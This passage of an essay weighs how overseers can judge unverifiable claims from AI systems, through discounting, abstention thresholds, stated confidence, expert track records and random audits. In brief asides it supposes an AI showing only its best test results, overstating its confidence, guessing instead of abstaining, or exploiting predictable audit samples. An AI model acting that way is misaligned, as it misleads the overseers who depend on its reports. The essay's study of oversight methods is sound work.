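Milgrom reaches a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes anything left out is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". In a variant, the buyer has time to examine only some of the data. The salesman then shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. By the same reasoning, an overseer who sees the five best of an AI's 20 test results should assume the other 15 are no better than the fifth.

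Overseers should discount a claim for lacking support only if the AI could have provided some. An AI that has read a company's annual report and claims that revenue rose by 12% could easily have given a page number. If it claims that revenue will rise by 12% next year, there is no page to cite, so the lack of a citation is no reason to discount the claim.

The formula for an empty search applies here too. Suppose the overseer gives a claim a probability of 0.6 before checking whether it comes with support, and false claims never come with valid support. If 90% of true claims of that kind come with support, its absence lowers the probability to 0.13. If none do, the probability stays at 0.6. Missing support can therefore justify more than fully discounting a claim, because the claim can end up less credible than it was before the AI made it.

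Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. But a speaker may be silent because they have nothing to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would affect only their company's share price. One explanation is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast at all, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. An AI may likewise leave out a page number because it never found the page, or because nobody asked for one. The overseer should therefore ask for the page number before drawing conclusions, since even an invented one can be checked.

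Sometimes support exists but would take too much effort to explain. In Grossman's example, a doctor would have to give a patient the equivalent of four years of medical school to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers. The doctor could instead claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient couldn't easily verify that.

Grossman suggests that a warranty can replace the missing explanation. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily tell when it breaks down, so the seller can guarantee it against breakdowns. A company selling AI-written software could similarly promise to pay for failures. That promise helps only if failures show up in time and the company can afford to pay for them.

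People tend to be less sceptical of silence than would be optimal in these models. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not suspicious enough when information was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Overseers rarely get such feedback on claims they cannot verify, so they may well make the same mistake.

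### The burden of proof in fact-checking

Fact-checkers have made it a rule to discount claims that come without evidence. In 2011 the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact listed "burden of proof" among its principles, by which it meant that speakers have to back up their own factual statements. It repeated this in 2013. Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking* reproduces the principle in full, including PolitiFact's promise to try to verify statements itself.

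PolitiFact's procedure meets some of the conditions that make missing evidence informative. Its writers must ask the source of a claim for support, so they have reason to think that a speaker who provides none has none. They also choose only statements rooted in verifiable facts, and they judge each on the information available when the speaker made it. An overseer could use the same routine for an AI's claims about documents or test results, but not for its forecasts.

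The principle is less clear about what to conclude when nobody finds any evidence. PolitiFact's scale has six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and none means undetermined. According to Ballotpedia, the Washington Post's Fact Checker does not demand complete proof and has a separate symbol for claims that are too difficult to verify or need more time or data.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some fact-checkers used labels such as "no evidence" and "unsupported". Poynter (2020), an American journalism organisation, counted at least 107 "no evidence" articles among more than 7,800 fact-checks from around the world. In one example, British Twitter accounts claimed that suicides had risen by 200% during lockdown. FactCheckNI found no public data to support the claim but could not show that it was false.

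Poynter's article recommends warning people about doubtful content and asking them not to share it. This is sensible advice for claims that could hurt people if false. The advice doesn't establish how likely a claim is to be true, although some readers may take "no evidence" to mean "false".

### What discounting costs

In the earlier example of a report with 100 claims, 18 of the 30 undetermined claims are true. Acting on a true claim gains 1, and acting on a false one loses 3. An overseer who fully discounts all 30 gets 0, which is better than the −18 from acting on all of them, but loses the benefit of the 18 true claims.

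If the loss from acting on a false claim were only 1, acting on all 30 claims would yield 18 − 12 = +6, and full discounting would miss that gain. The two policies do equally well when the loss is 1.5. The right discount therefore depends on the stakes as well as on how credible the claims are.

The overseer may also have options between acting fully and doing nothing. Suppose they can act on a claim provisionally, for example by ordering an inspection before an expensive repair, and that this gains 0.5 if the claim is true and loses 0.5 if it is false. Acting provisionally on all 30 claims yields 9 − 6 = +3, even if acting fully on a false claim would lose 3. An overseer who gives the claims no weight may miss this option.

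Partial discounting can go wrong too. Suppose the overseer would have given each of the 30 claims a probability of 0.2 before the AI made it. The AI's assertion has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the probability to 0.6. An overseer who cautiously halves the ratio to 3 arrives at 0.43. If acting on a true claim gains 1 point and acting on a false one loses 1, the overseer needs a probability above 0.5 to act. They therefore act on none of the 30 claims and miss the same 6 points as someone who ignored the AI.

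One advantage of full discounting is that the overseer does not need to estimate how many claims are true. An overseer who does not know that 18 of the 30 claims are true knows only that acting on all of them at equal stakes will yield between −30 and +30, while doing nothing will yield 0. This certainty may be a good reason to ignore unsupported claims when a mistake would be disastrous, but it is a poor one when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

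### Claims that would be news to the overseer

One objection to discounting is that it throws away the very claims people consult a capable AI for. A new explanation for a disease or an unexpected fault in a design will often have little existing support, and the overseer will usually have thought it unlikely.

Bayes' rule partly confirms this worry. If the overseer gave a claim a 1% chance beforehand, a likelihood ratio of 10 raises that chance to only about 9%. The overseer is right not to believe the claim yet, since most claims this surprising from such a source would be false.

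Surprising claims can also damage the AI's credibility. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes two Bayesian models in which an implausible statement lowers the hearer's belief that the source is reliable. For example, an AI might know the answer nine times out of ten and otherwise make the claim whether or not it is true. When it makes a claim that the overseer gave a 1% chance, the probability that it knew the answer falls from 90% to about 8%. If the claim later turns out to be true, that probability returns to 90%.

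*Knowledge through social networks* describes how a hearer can judge an unfamiliar source's reliability by how plausible its statements are. The method works badly when the hearer's own beliefs are wrong. A nineteenth-century physicist who used it would have lost trust in an AI that correctly denied the existence of the aether.

Overseers can avoid much of this loss by using unsupported claims to decide what to investigate. Suppose testing a new idea takes 1 unit of resources, and a confirmed discovery is worth 50. If the idea has a 1% chance of being right, the test loses 0.5 units on average. If the AI's claim raises that chance to 9%, the test gains 3.5 units on average. An overseer who gave the claim no weight would skip a test that is worth running even though the claim is probably false.

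This defence of novel claims depends on the AI being more likely to make them when they are true. An AI with a ratio of 1, which is equally likely to make a claim whether it is true or false, can produce just as many exciting ideas, but testing them would lose 0.5 each on average.

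## Requiring the AI to abstain or state its confidence

Discounting leaves the overseer to separate good claims from bad ones after the AI has made them. The AI may be better able to do this, because it may have information about its own reliability that the overseer lacks. In the report of 100 claims, for example, the AI was much more confident of some undetermined claims than of others, but the overseer did not know which ones.

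An AI can express its uncertainty by abstaining, which means leaving out claims it is unsure of or answering "I don't know". It can also attach a probability to every claim. Neither method requires the overseer to find new evidence, so both could help even with forecasts and other claims that no one can verify today.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Language models often state falsehoods confidently when they could have admitted that they didn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way developers grade models encourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who train and select models for high scores therefore end up with models that guess. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3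 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

Suppose two AIs take a 1,000-question test that counts only correct answers. Each knows 600 of the answers and would guess right on a fifth of the rest. If one abstains when it doesn't know and the other guesses, the guesser ranks higher, with 680 points to 600, even though it gives 320 wrong answers and the other gives none.

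Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular evaluations and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than its GPT-5-mini, but it attempted almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Web search reduces the number of questions that a model can't answer, but the incentive to guess remains whenever a search finds nothing.

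### The threshold rule

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The overseer picks a confidence threshold t, the probability of being right above which the AI should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the AI's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

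p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is above zero only if p is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only then. In ordinary grading t is 0, so there is no penalty and any guess is worth making.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if p = 0.6 | Expected score if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
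| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, as Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise an AI's expected score whenever its chance of being right was above 2/3, so an AI that was 70% sure would gain by ignoring the instruction. The 2026 paper gives the correct figure of 3. It also describes an equivalent rule, under which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining t. If t is 0.75, the AI should answer only if its chance of being right is above 0.75.

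Some school exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalised wrong answers. Some AI evaluations do too. On AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0, which implies a confidence threshold of 50% for answering.

A newer idea is to tell the AI the penalty for a wrong answer. Otherwise, an AI that is 60% sure has no basis for deciding whether to answer, because no single policy does best under every penalty. The right penalty depends on the harm a mistake would do. As Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator.

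### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with stated confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still answered too often and scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. A negative score at 0.75 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right.

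The same experiment tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the question didn't mention a penalty, this method lowered the accuracy of all four models, with GPT-5 falling from 49% to 42%. When the question stated a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a method they would adopt if they penalised errors.

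Moon examined whether models respond to the threshold itself or just to the suggestion that they might abstain. The main test used 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

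A high rate of abstention is therefore poor evidence that an AI is following the rule. An AI whose beliefs stay the same should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one, but one of Moon's models did this on 40% of the questions.

Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Two larger models scored 0.46 and 0.31, but they still hardly changed how often they abstained on real questions. None of the models in the study had more than 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better.

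### Whether confidence drives abstention

Models that set the threshold badly might still use their confidence to decide when to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, first gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four possible answers each. They estimated the model's confidence from the probability it assigned to its chosen option, adjusted using a separate set of questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The model abstained on 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones about ten times as strongly as other factors, such as question difficulty. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

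To test whether low confidence causes abstention, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity they could change. They measured how this activity differed between questions the model was more and less confident about, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered 500 new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. The researchers attributed about 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model acted on its confidence. This is good evidence that low confidence causes abstention, at least in this model.

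An AI that uses its confidence to decide when to abstain can still abstain too often or too rarely. GPT-4o gave 637 right answers and 363 wrong ones without the option to abstain, and 300 right and 134 wrong with it. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, the option lowered its score from 274 to 166. If a wrong answer loses 3, the option raised its score from −452 to −102, but always abstaining would still have scored higher.

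Kumaran and colleagues also told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. Both the threshold and the model's confidence strongly affected whether it abstained, but models followed the instruction only loosely. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so an AI that followed the instruction would have answered every question.

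The wording mattered here too. The instruction that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, and the researchers tried 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well. They also told the models to estimate their chance of being right before comparing it with the threshold. This may partly explain why the threshold had more effect than in Moon's experiments.

### Training models to follow a threshold

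Earlier attempts to train one model to follow many different thresholds had failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a common training method called GRPO. The model answers each question several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. If four of eight answers are right and four are wrong, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones get −1 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9, so the model gets no signal that the threshold matters.

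Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. Without it, a few questions with high thresholds can dominate the training, because the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as t approaches 1. The researchers therefore shrink the rewards for these questions, and more strongly as training goes on. At any given threshold, they shrink the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one by the same factor, so answering still raises the expected reward only when p is greater than t.

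They trained a model with 4 billion parameters this way and averaged its results over eight tests. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A single model can therefore learn to respond to the threshold, although its accuracy at the 0.9 threshold was below 90%.

The results were much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge. The model got 4.75% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer still averaged 38 percentage points below the threshold. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, fell short by 37 points. Both would have scored better by never answering. This is discouraging for overseers, since many unverifiable claims are about obscure facts of this kind.

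Moon also trained a model with 7 billion parameters at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3 but 31% at the stricter 0.5. A version trained at four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, this version went back to answering 93%.

A developer can also train a separate program to decide which of the model's answers to release, without changing the model. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this approach with training the model itself, using Qwen3-14B. Training the model brought no consistent gain. The separate program, which estimates the probability that each answer is right, worked better on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It released 30.9% of the answers with an error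 rate of 14.5%, while a filter based on the model's own estimates released 20.2% with an error rate of 23.0%.

On NQ-Open, a set of questions from a different source, the separate program scored lower than it would have by never answering. Moon had a similar result with a filter tuned on TriviaQA and applied to another question set at a threshold of 0.75. Both filters relied on similar questions with known answers, which an overseer may not have for unverifiable claims.

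### Attaching a probability to each claim

An AI that abstains applies one threshold for everybody and withholds any claim that falls below it. With a threshold of 0.75, the engineer in the earlier example would never hear about a crack in the bridge that the AI considers 30% likely. If the AI states its probabilities, each overseer can choose a threshold to suit the decision, and 30% may be enough to justify an inspection.

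Developers can train an AI to do this with a proper scoring rule, under which reporting its real estimate earns the best expected score. In RLCR, which Mehul Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, the AI gives an answer along with a confidence c between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (y − c)² = 2cy − c².

If an AI reports confidence c in an answer that is right with probability q, it earns 2cq − c² on average, which is highest when c equals q. An AI that is 60% sure expects 0.36 if it reports 0.6, but only 0.27 if it reports 0.9. The score must include a reward for being right, because an AI that lost points only for the squared error, (y − c)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0.

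This reward is closely related to the threshold rule. Multiplying the threshold rule's scores by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. He and colleagues prove that, if the AI answers whenever c is at least t, the RLCR reward is twice the average of this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Training an AI to state a good probability therefore amounts to training it for every threshold at once.

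The same paper compares RLCR with RLEC, using a simple program to drop any RLCR answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. RLCR scored higher with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214) and RLEC with the larger one (0.261 against 0.236), so neither is clearly better. RLCR did poorly on the obscure facts in SimpleQA-Verified, where the larger RLCR model scored −0.311, about the same as a model rewarded only for right answers (−0.309). The larger RLCR model also reported its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so an overseer could not apply a threshold of 0.75 precisely.

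A long report contains many claims, and a developer could score each one separately and add up the scores. But the AI also chooses which claims to include. If it reports its confidence honestly, a claim that is right with probability q scores q² on average, so even a claim with a 0.3 probability of being right adds 0.09 to the total. An AI that maximises the total would fill its report with doubtful claims. Averaging the scores instead would discourage it from including them. A report with one claim at 0.9 has an expected score of 0.81, and adding a claim at 0.3 lowers that to 0.45. Developers therefore have to decide how much they want to hear about unlikely possibilities before choosing a scoring method.

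### What honest confidence is worth

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, as in the original 100-claim example, acting on a claim has a positive expected value only if its probability of being true is above 0.75. A calibrated and candid AI leaves out the 15 undetermined claims to which it gives a probability of 0.3 and keeps the 15 to which it gives 0.9. The overseer can act on the claims it keeps without checking any of them, for an expected value of 13.5 − 4.5 = +9. This is half of the 18 expected with perfect knowledge.

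If the AI states its probabilities instead of abstaining, the overseer gets the same +9 and can also adapt to other stakes. Suppose acting on a false claim loses only 0.2, which lowers the break-even probability to 1/6. Acting on the 15 claims held at 0.3 then adds an expected 4.5 − 2.1 = +2.4. An overseer whose AI had abstained on those claims would miss this gain.

These gains depend on the AI's confidence being accurate and honest. If the AI reports 0.9 on all 30 claims, the overseer acts on all of them and again loses 18. Smaller errors can also cause a loss. If only 11 of the 15 claims reported at 0.9 are true, acting on them yields 11 − 12 = −1, which is worse than ignoring the AI.

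### Claims the AI knows but nobody can check

The main objection to relying on abstention is that it depends on the AI's confidence, not on whether the overseer can verify the claim. An AI may have learned the name of a village schoolteacher in 1920 from a local history that the overseer can't get hold of. If it is 95% sure, it should answer under the threshold rule, but the overseer still can't verify the claim. Conversely, an AI may withhold a sales figure because it is only 30% sure, even though the overseer could look it up in a minute.

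Abstention can therefore reduce the number of unverifiable claims in a report, but the overseer must still decide whether to believe those that remain. The overseer could instead tell the AI to leave out everything they can't check. In the 100-claim report, that would give up the expected gain of 9, just as full discounting does. The AI would also need to know what each overseer can check.

A related problem is that the threshold rule and RLCR can score an answer only once it has been judged right or wrong. That judgment can be difficult even for questions with known answers. Terven and colleagues had a person review 150 responses, with suggested labels from ChatGPT, and found 40 right answers that their automatic grading had marked as errors. An undetermined claim has no verdict to score against, and the obvious workarounds distort what the AI learns to report.

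Suppose the AI assigns a claim a 0.9 probability of being true, and checks support 20% of true claims of that kind, refute 80% of false ones, and leave the rest undetermined. If the overseer scores undetermined claims as wrong, the AI scores best by reporting the probability that a check will support the claim, which is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so it learns to predict the checker's verdict rather than the truth. If the overseer leaves undetermined claims out of the scoring, the AI scores best by reporting the probability that the claim is true given that a check settles it, which is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.69. This second distortion disappears if checks settle true and false claims equally often, but an overseer will rarely know whether they do. Penalizing only refuted claims can also make an AI abstain, but it gives the AI no reason to be accurate about claims that no check will refute.

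The overseer can eventually score a forecast, but can never score a claim about what would have happened without a price cut. For such a claim, they can only use the AI's stated confidence. The AI learned to state its confidence on other claims, so the overseer has to assume that a given level of confidence means the same thing for this one.

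## Weighting claims by the AI's track record

An overseer who doubts an AI's stated confidence can instead use its track record, which is the share of its checkable past claims that turned out to be true. If nine out of ten of those claims were true, the overseer might give the AI's next claim a probability of about 0.9 without any separate evidence for it.

An overseer can weight claims by the AI's track record without following its reasoning or relying on it to be honest about its own reliability. People trust mechanics and doctors in much the same way. The overseer can also assign a probability to claims that no check can settle, as long as the AI's past accuracy is a good guide to those claims.

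### How a novice can judge an expert

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree about something the layperson can't assess. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

Most of these have obvious weaknesses. Expert arguments rest largely on statements that only other experts can judge. Agreement from others counts as evidence only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false, so a thousand followers who believe whatever a guru says add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Bias is easier for a layperson to spot. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. But both experts may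 be biased.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice who can't judge an expert's claims when they are made can still count how many were right if that becomes obvious later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. A person who could never have diagnosed a broken air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair. Repeated success is hard to explain by luck when there were thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of all those available.

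Goldman admits that novices often can't get an expert's track record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to investigate an expert witness. Overseers of AI are better placed because they can ask a model hundreds of questions in an afternoon and keep every answer.

### Cooke's classical model

Since the late 1980s, risk analysts have used a formal version of this idea, the classical model developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. They use it for questions that existing data can't answer, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes it step by step.

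The experts answer two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the analyst wants answered. The calibration questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively.

These three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert's probabilities are right, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. Let p₁ to p₄ be these expected shares and s₁ to s₄ the shares in which the true values actually fell. Over N questions, the mismatch is

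D = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that an expert whose probabilities were right would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means a close match, and analysts usually take a score below 0.05 as a sign of poor calibration.

An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores how informative the answers are. For each question, the analyst finds an overall span that covers all the experts' answers and calculates the fraction rₖ of it that each of the expert's four ranges covers. The information score is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), averaged over the questions. It is 0 if the expert spreads probability evenly over the whole span, and it rises as the probability becomes more concentrated.

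An expert's weight is proportional to their statistical accuracy times their information. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst picks the cutoff that gives the best-scoring combination on the calibration questions. The answer to each target question is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

Suppose two experts answer ten calibration questions about percentages, with an overall span of 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, expert A answers 30, 50 and 70 every time, and expert B answers 40, 50 and 60. One true value is below 30, two are between 30 and 40, two between 40 and 50, two between 50 and 60, two between 60 and 70, and one is above 70.

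| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four ranges | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Mismatch D | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Accuracy × information | 0.46 | 0.002 |

B's ranges are half as wide as A's, but six of the ten true values fall outside them, when only one in ten should. With a cutoff of 0.05, B gets no weight. Even without a cutoff, A would get 99.5% of the weight. But if B's accuracy had been 0.39, the product would have been 0.45 and the two experts would have had almost equal weights.

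Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into such differences in accuracy. In their example, two experts gave identical low and high values on ten questions. One expert's middle values were exactly right four times, but that expert scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the model counts an exact match as falling in the range below the middle value. The model still uses these scores to set the weights, so exactly correct answers can reduce an expert's influence.

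The method assumes that performance on the calibration questions predicts performance on the target questions. Hanea and Nane therefore want both sets to share a format and require the same kind of judgment, not just memory. They prefer calibration questions about figures that will be published soon after the experts answer. This matters particularly for AI because a model may have seen older answers in training.

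### Whether the weights work on new questions

The obvious alternative to performance weights is to weight every expert equally, which requires no calibration questions. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared the two methods in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. When they scored the combined judgments on the same questions used to set the weights, performance weights did better in all but one study.

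That comparison favours performance weights, because they were fitted to those questions. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights on 80% of the calibration questions and scored the combinations on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher on accuracy times information in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this strong would be about 0.001.

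However, performance weights were less statistically accurate than equal weights on the held-out questions. They scored higher on the combined index because their answers were about twice as informative. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) found the same pattern in 49 studies. Performance weights scored higher on the combined index in 42 of them, but their average accuracy score was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights.

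A score of 0.43 is not alarming, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. But most of the held-out sets had only two or three questions, too few to reveal moderate miscalibration. An overseer who wants narrow estimates has good reason to prefer performance weights, but the case for them is weaker if the overseer mainly needs claims made with 80% confidence to be true about 80% of the time.

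Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in skill or some are just lucky. For each panel, they randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the members 1,000 times. If the differences were luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 panels, average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck would produce only two or three such panels. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others, at least across the calibration questions. The true answers to the target questions rarely became known, so the studies could seldom test the weights on those questions.

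Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, had tested performance on new questions years earlier. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the answer to the missing one. Performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

Cooke (2008) replied in *Response to discussants* by splitting the questions in each of 13 larger studies into halves and using each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is 0.0047, which is still low, although two comparisons from the same panel are not fully independent.

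Cooke also argued that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert puts the probability of heads at 0.8 and another at 0.2. They have done equally well, so they get equal weights, and their combined forecast is 0.5. Removing one tails result gives the first expert four times the second's weight, which lowers the combined probability of tails to 0.32 for the removed toss. Removing a heads result likewise lowers the combined probability of heads to 0.32. This is a fair objection to Clemen's test, but the example also shows how much a single question can change the weights.

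Clemen also asked whether the method gives experts a reason to report honestly on every question. Cooke's model scores the whole set of answers together, so an expert could offset ranges that are too narrow on some questions with ranges that are too wide on others. Scoring each answer separately with a proper scoring rule would remove the incentive to do this. Cooke objects that such scores can favour badly calibrated experts. In his example, two experts each make 1,000 forecasts of rain, 100 each at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. It rains exactly as often as the first expert forecasts, while for the second it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second expert is badly calibrated but gets the better score, 0.835 to 0.665.

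An overseer might well agree with that score. Suppose acting on a forecast of rain gains 1 if it rains and loses 3 if it doesn't, so the overseer acts only on the forecasts of 85% and 95%. The perfectly calibrated expert's forecasts yield 40 + 80 = 120, while the other expert's yield 200. Calibration makes probabilities easier to use, but it doesn't measure how well a source separates true claims from false ones.

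### Track records for AI models

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted the classical model to panels of language models answering multiple-choice exam questions. Each model gave a probability for every option. In each subject, the researchers used 20% of the questions to set the weights and the other 80% to test them. They replaced Cooke's two scores with a simpler one, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the right answers, and weighted each model in proportion to it. A model that typically gave the right answer a probability of 0.8 therefore got twice the weight of one that typically gave it 0.4.

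With three strong models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), the weights raised accuracy on the easier of two exams only from 93.9%, the result with equal weights, to 94.0%. On the harder exam, with a more mixed panel of seven models, they raised it from 83.8% to 87.8%. But the best model alone scored 88.0%, so an overseer who used the record to pick one model would have done as well. Weighting seems most useful for limiting the influence of weak models, and it adds less when the overseer already knows which model is best.

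An overseer with one AI can use its record to estimate the probability that a claim is true. In the report of 100 claims, checking found 60 true and 10 false, a record of 60 out of 70, or about 86%. If the 30 undetermined claims were equally reliable, acting on all of them would yield

30 × (4 × 60/70 − 3) ≈ +12.9.

The actual result is −18, because only 18 of the 30 are true. A 95% confidence interval for the AI's accuracy on claims like the 70 runs from about 76% to 92%, entirely above the break-even probability of 75%, so bad luck in a small sample doesn't explain the error. The record was accurate for the claims it covered, but the claims an overseer can check may differ from those the overseer can't.

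Breaking the record down by type of claim can help. Suppose the 70 checked claims were 50 figures copied from documents and 20 explanations of why something happened, and the AI got 48 of the figures and 12 of the explanations right. If the undetermined claims are all explanations, the relevant record is 60%, which correctly predicts a loss of 18. But that record is based on only 20 claims, and the overseer still has to assume that the explanations they could check resemble those they couldn't.

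### Random audits

Many claims are undetermined only because checking all of them would take too long. The overseer can thoroughly check a random sample of these claims. This way, the overseer doesn't have to assume that the undetermined claims resemble the ones that were easy to check.

Suppose all 30 undetermined claims are of this kind and the overseer can afford to check 10. With 12 false claims among the 30, the probability that the audit misses every one of them is the number of ways to pick 10 of the 18 true claims, divided by the number of ways to pick any 10 of the 30:

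43,758 / 30,045,015 ≈ 0.15%.

An audit this size will therefore almost certainly show that something is wrong, but it is much less useful for catching rare errors. If only one of the 30 claims were false, the audit would miss it two times out of three.

Estimating how many claims are false is harder than finding one false claim. Suppose the overseer checks 10 of 30 claims, acts on those that are true, and also acts on the other 20 if at least 8 of the 10 are true. Even though only 60% of the 30 claims are true, there is about a 12% chance that at least 8 of the sampled claims will be, and acting on the unchecked claims would then produce a net loss of at least 20. The audit still gains about 3.6 on average before the cost of checking, so it is worth doing if each check costs less than about 0.36.

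The overseer has to choose the sample at random, after the AI has made its claims. If they pick claims that look easy to check, or the AI can predict which ones they will pick, the sampled claims may be more accurate than the rest. Dropping sampled claims that prove too hard to settle causes a similar problem.

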